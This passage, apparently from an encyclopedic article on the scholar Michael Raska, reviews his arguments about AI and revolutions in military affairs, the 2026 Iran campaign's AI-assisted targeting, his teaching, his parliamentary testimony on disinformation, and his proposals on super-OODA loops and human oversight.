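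Raska partly answers this with his caveats. In the NIDS paper he called trust the critical question, especially for systems whose failure could kill people. He quoted the engineer Missy Cummings, who warned that similar promises had often ended in "costly system failures". He expected armed forces to use AI widely, but that does not mean he thought it would be safe. But his claims vary in strength. Insight Turkey quotes him as writing that the AI-RMA "signifies a real disruptive shift in warfare", whereas in the NIDS paper he wrote only that "one could argue" that a sixth wave had emerged.

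CSET accepts the RMA as a useful concept but doubts that AI qualifies as one yet. Of the four components it examined, it found rapid but uneven progress in technology, some in new military systems, and very little in new ways of operating or new organisation. Neither the United States nor China had reorganised its forces around AI. Singapore is a partial exception. Raska noted in 2022 that it had combined military intelligence, cyber defence, electronic defence and information operations in a Digital and Intelligence Service with the same standing as the army, navy and air force. But AI was only one reason to create such a service, so this is weak evidence of an AI revolution.

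Others doubt the RMA idea itself. *Putting the digital revolution in context* (Defense News, 2021) argues that the 1990s continued the rapid evolution in technology and operations under way since the Second World War, rather than bringing a revolution. Wirtz regards the drone war in Ukraine as the next phase of the information-based RMA that Soviet theorists first identified in the 1970s. On that view, AI is part of the same long change, and dividing that change into six waves exaggerates the breaks. Gray's 1996 article gives reasons to expect any advantage to be short-lived: opponents respond to what worked before, technology spreads, and dependence on information creates new weaknesses.

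Raska agrees with more of this than his talk of waves suggests. He described the record of the first five waves as "distinctly less than revolutionary", and adversarial machine learning is a good example of the new weaknesses Gray had in mind. He disagrees with the sceptics mostly about whether the three differences are large enough to produce a different result this time. He does not say what evidence would settle this, and his argument fits either outcome, because the constraints would explain why AI had failed to transform warfare. CSET is more helpful because it names signs that would show a transformation, such as new doctrine built around AI and dependable methods for testing it.

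### The 2026 campaign against Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, provides a partial test. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System software to help generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

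Raska's point about commercial technology has held up well. In December 2022 he named Project Maven as an early sign of the AI wave, and by 2026 its targeting work relied on a general-purpose model from a civilian company. The campaign also showed that an armed force that buys its AI from civilian firms may have to bargain with them over its use, a consequence he did not discuss in the NIDS paper. Anthropic tried to enforce limits on how the military used Claude, and after the dispute the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

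He was also right that algorithms would shape human decisions. The expectation that AI would only watch data streams and fly supervised drones no longer matches practice, though limiting it to those tasks may still be good advice. A count of targets does not show how many were correct, and people tend to defer to confident, precisely worded recommendations. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Fluent answers can therefore be wrong, but these rates are a poor guide to errors in targeting, where the model works from intelligence that analysts supply.

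The case for a revolution is weaker. Soviet theorists in the 1980s had already described finding targets quickly and striking them precisely, and the campaign did this faster. The comparison with 2003 is also rough, since the two wars had different aims and AI was not the only thing that had changed in 23 years. And Iran is not a peer with an AI-RMA of its own, so the campaign doesn't show whether rivals could cancel out the American advantage, which is the question Raska raises.

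The constraints Raska listed in 2021 are easy to see in the Pentagon's recent efforts to adopt AI. In January 2026 it required its organisations to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. It also set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, then missed it. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon hasn't added the testing facilities, staff and legal capacity needed to judge so many new models, and that operators who don't know how a system fails will learn to distrust and work around it.

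## Teaching, advice and public commentary on military AI

Raska thinks education can help solve the Pentagon's problem of operators who don't know how their AI systems fail. He wants officers to learn to question an algorithm's recommendations. He has taught officers and graduate students since at least the mid-2010s. Since 2018 he has also given evidence to Singapore's parliament and joined advisory groups in Europe.

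### Teaching

RSIS lists three modules under his name, all close to his research: one on the RMA and force transformation, one on the international relations of Korea, and one on cyber and information warfare, called "Conflicts in the Digital Age".

*Conflicts in the Digital Age* (Raska, 2023) set out a thirteen-week seminar for students with no technical background. The seminar began with history and theory, then turned to how states and other groups use cyber operations for political ends. In week 12, students simulated a cyber crisis. Seventy percent of the marks came from an opinion article of exactly 1,000 words, a cyber defence strategy written in groups of three, and a policy memo. Raska publishes much of his own work in similar forms.

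The reading list included his article on the sixth RMA wave and works by well-known sceptics, including Thomas Rid's "Cyber War Will Not Take Place" and Colin Gray's monograph on why the sky is not falling. Students discussed whether cyber war exists. None of the thirteen weekly topics was AI, though it came up in a few of the readings.

Raska had lectured at the Goh Keng Swee Command and Staff College, the Singapore Armed Forces' staff college, by about 2015, according to the Asan Institute. RSIS dates his visiting lectureships at the Australian War College in Canberra to 2023 and 2024. ICDS describes his Australian posts as visiting fellowships at the Australian Defence College, which includes the War College. He has also taught at the NATO Defence College, though RSIS gives no date.

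Raska has done research and teaching for Singapore's defence ministry, its Defence Science and Technology Agency and every branch of the armed forces. His biographies don't describe this work in detail. The work probably gives him a better view of Singapore's military plans than an outsider has, but may also make him more careful about criticising them in public.

### Evidence to parliament on online falsehoods

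In January 2018 Singapore's parliament set up a committee to examine the deliberate spread of falsehoods online and how the country should respond, including through legislation. Raska testified on 14 March, the first of eight days of public hearings, according to the Parliament of Singapore's *Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods*.

In his written evidence, *Cyber-Enabled Information Conflicts in East Asia* (2018), Raska treated falsehoods as one part of a wider form of conflict in which attackers break into networks and try to change what people believe, in peacetime as well as in war. Victims often cannot tell who is responsible or what the attacker wants, so a government can pursue a political goal without visibly committing its armed forces.

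One of his examples was a July 2016 attack on Vietnam's two largest airports, where flight screens showed messages criticising Vietnam's claims in the South China Sea. A Chinese "patriotic" hacker group claimed responsibility, which left the Chinese government's role unclear. He also described China's "Three Warfares", a concept its Central Military Commission approved in 2003, which combines psychological operations, media manipulation and legal warfare. Taiwan has historically been the main target of such campaigns.

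At the hearing he argued that Singapore was especially vulnerable to information warfare despite being militarily stronger than its neighbours, according to RSIS's *Despite Military Prowess, Singapore "Vulnerable to Disinformation Campaigns"* (2018). ARY News reported his view that cyber attacks and online falsehoods could have the same political impact as a military strike. He asked how Singapore could deter or respond militarily to such attacks when they might come from far away.

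His diagnosis was more useful than his advice, which mostly repeats his paper's findings. He wrote that Singapore should study strategic competition in East Asia and that its armed forces would probably have to redefine victory. He proposed no legislation. He fairly reported the sceptics' view that information operations cannot coerce or deter an opponent by themselves, but his examples don't refute it, because the hacked airport screens show only that such attacks happen and not that they achieve much politically.

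Raska mentioned AI only briefly in this evidence, as a tool for attackers, alongside botnets, and as one of several technologies that would change future warfare. He did not discuss AI-generated text or video, which have since become a large part of the debate on disinformation.

The committee considered 169 written submissions and heard 65 individuals and organisations. The Parliament of Singapore's *Report of the Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods* concluded that online falsehoods were a real and serious problem for Singapore and paid specific attention to state-sponsored campaigns. Raska's subject was state-sponsored campaigns, but witnesses from Ukraine, Latvia and the Czech Republic, who knew Russian campaigns at first hand, testified the day after him. The report's attention to such campaigns is therefore weak evidence that he influenced it.

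### Advisory posts in Europe

Raska is a member of the academic review committee of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn. The committee's name suggests that he assesses scholarly papers. HCSS dates his selection to 2024, while RSIS lists the post under 2025. They could both be right if the centre chose him in 2024 for work in 2025.

Also in 2024, he joined the expert advisory group of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Dutch government launched the commission at a 2023 summit in The Hague, and HCSS acts as its secretariat. Raska's main known contribution is a policy note on AI and combat decisions, published in April 2025. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) makes four recommendations to the commission and others who work on AI governance. Britain's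 foreign ministry funded the series of notes, but the experts chose their own topics.

The note carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the commission as a whole. HCSS (2026) reported on the commission's part in that year's REAIM summit. Raska's membership of the advisory group is not a good reason to credit him with the commission's collective conclusions or the results of the summit.

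When Raska joined HCSS as a fellow in 2025, he said he wanted to connect research on military innovation in East Asia to Europe's security, and to develop new ways of mapping how countries innovate. The fellowship is connected to his role on the commission, since HCSS also runs the commission's secretariat and published his note.

### Israel and the "digital fog of war"

Raska has written for general readers since 2012. By August 2025 he had published 39 RSIS commentaries, many on China, Korea, Singapore or cyber conflict. The first with AI in its title appeared in April 2024, though he and Bitzinger had written a newspaper article called "AI's Impact on Military Power" in 2019.

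Much of his recent commentary began with the war between Israel and Hamas. Four days after the attack of 7 October 2023, he published a commentary on "the myth of a technology shield" and its lessons for Singapore. In April 2024 he wrote in *The Straits Times* that Israel's forces had shown the power of AI, but that the technology was a "double-edged sword", a phrase he repeated in a Kyodo News article that November. He cited the April article in the policy note when he warned that people may be unable to check a machine's sources or reasoning during a fast engagement.

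He calls the resulting confusion the "digital fog of war", a phrase he had used in a *Straits Times* article in November 2023. The ordinary fog of war is battlefield uncertainty, often because commanders know too little. The digital kind arises when several AI systems of varying reliability interpret large amounts of data faster than people can follow. For example, an analyst with three conflicting machine assessments of a building may be no surer who is inside than an analyst with none.

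### The super-OODA loop

Raska began writing about AI-enabled "super-OODA loops" in a 2024 article for the *Air Power Journal*. The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who argued that a pilot who went through the four steps faster than an opponent would force that opponent to keep reacting. By "super" Raska means that the loop runs at machine speed, beyond human cognitive limits, not that it is better. He presented the idea to general readers in RSIS's *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025) and developed it in the policy note.

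| Stage | Human-driven loop | Loop with today's technology | Super-OODA loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | The pilot's eyes and basic sensors | Live data from satellites, drones and radar | Sensing that predicts what an enemy will do |
| Orient | Personal training and experience | AI merges the data and finds patterns | Machine learning constantly updates a model of the situation and the enemy |
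| Decide | Intuition, doctrine and rules of engagement | Software recommends options and automates some urgent decisions | Machines decide, with limited human oversight |
| Act | Manual, at the speed of human reactions and the chain of command | Partly automated, as in missile defence | Machines direct other machines under preset rules |

In the January commentary, Raska used Ukraine to illustrate the gain in speed. AI can go through drone footage in seconds and flag targets for commanders, whereas a person might need hours to review it. For the third stage, he wrote in the policy note that Singapore's armed forces were testing and gradually introducing a command system that matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options. Over the next two decades, he expects machines to take over more of the loop, such as in squadrons of uncrewed aircraft that make decisions together. People might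 then only set a mission's aims and supervise it at a high level. He accepted that the full super-OODA loop was still "largely academic and theoretical".

His examples support automating the first two stages better than the third. If AI cuts the study of drone footage from hours to seconds, a person can spend several minutes checking a target and the force will still be much faster than before. Removing the person saves little more time and loses a chance to catch mistakes. The case for removing the person is much stronger when intercepting a hypersonic missile, another of his examples, because the defenders may have only seconds and are shooting at a weapon. That argument doesn't justify the same autonomy in choosing targets on the ground.

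### The risks he identifies

Raska is most concerned about orientation, the stage at which people work out what is going on. In the policy note, he stressed that Boyd saw the larger advantage in disrupting how an opponent understood events, not in speed alone. Following the scholar James Johnson, Raska argued that automation could displace human understanding of events. He also shared the sceptics' worry that automated systems would be brittle.

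More data will not necessarily help. An unnamed defence AI expert told Raska that armed forces point their sensors based on what they have already analysed, and analyse what they already believe they need to know. A force that is wrong about where the enemy is could collect a lot of data about the wrong place. AI would let it do this faster, unless someone designed the system to look for evidence that the assumptions were wrong.

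Raska repeated his 2021 warning that enemies could deceive AI systems. In the January commentary, he added that a machine might mistake civilians for a threat, and asked, without answering, whether the developer, the commander or the government would be responsible. He also thinks faster decisions leave less time to judge whether force is proportionate or to stop a crisis from escalating. This risk grows if both sides automate, since each side's system could react to the other before either government understands what has happened.

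In January he presented the potential advantages at length and raised most of the dangers as questions near the end. His April policy note focuses on the loss of human understanding and is the better guide to his views on AI risk.

### The safeguards he proposes

Raska recommends teaching officers how AI works and how to challenge its output. He also recommends making people clearly responsible at every stage of the loop, with commanders able to question and override a system's recommendations. He says developers should test systems against deliberate deception and check their data, and governments should extend international rules beyond autonomous weapons to the software that supports surveillance and command.

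The last proposal is the most valuable because it addresses a gap in the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the policy does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They blame a mistaken assumption that such tools leave human judgement intact. The system that helped to generate and rank American targets in Iran in 2026 appears to be one of these tools. A rule that covers only weapons would not apply to it, even though it influences which places the weapons hit.

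The proposal for human override is harder to reconcile with the rest of his argument. A commander cannot question a decision that a machine makes and carries out in milliseconds. If the system waits for the commander, it loses some of the speed that made it attractive, and a government that fears its rivals won't wait may be tempted to remove the delay. Raska recognised that building systems for speed puts human override at risk, but he did not say how much speed armed forces should give up. One solution would be to require human approval wherever there is time for it and allow automatic action only for narrow tasks such as missile defence. Whoever set the rules in advance would then be responsible for those tasks.

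He also left out much of the detail that a regulator would need. In the commentary and the policy note, he did not call for a ban on autonomous weapons or list decisions that must always remain with people. He called for verification without explaining how one country could inspect another's secret software, which is easy to copy and change. The dangers he described come from error, deception, excessive speed and unclear responsibility. He did not discuss AI in nuclear command or the possibility that an AI system might pursue aims its operators did not intend.

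### Training drone operators

In August 2025 Raska turned to drones, after Singapore's defence minister announced new training for every recruit who entered the army from July. In *How to Train a Drone Warrior, with Lessons from Ukraine*, published by RSIS, he argues that innovation in Ukraine's drone war spreads through networks of inventive practitioners who experiment and adapt as they fight, not through orders from the top. The difficulty for Singapore is to make this way of innovating a lasting part of how its armed forces work.

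The view is consistent with his earlier writing. He had blamed South Korea's slow progress partly on a habit of waiting for instructions, and in 2017 he wrote that Singapore's forces needed "space for mavericks". But an army cannot easily make improvisation official. A standard drone course can teach every recruit the basics, though its tactics may be out of date by the time instructors approve them. Singapore is also not fighting a war in which it could test ideas, so it would need realistic exercises where junior soldiers can try unapproved methods and fail without harming their careers.
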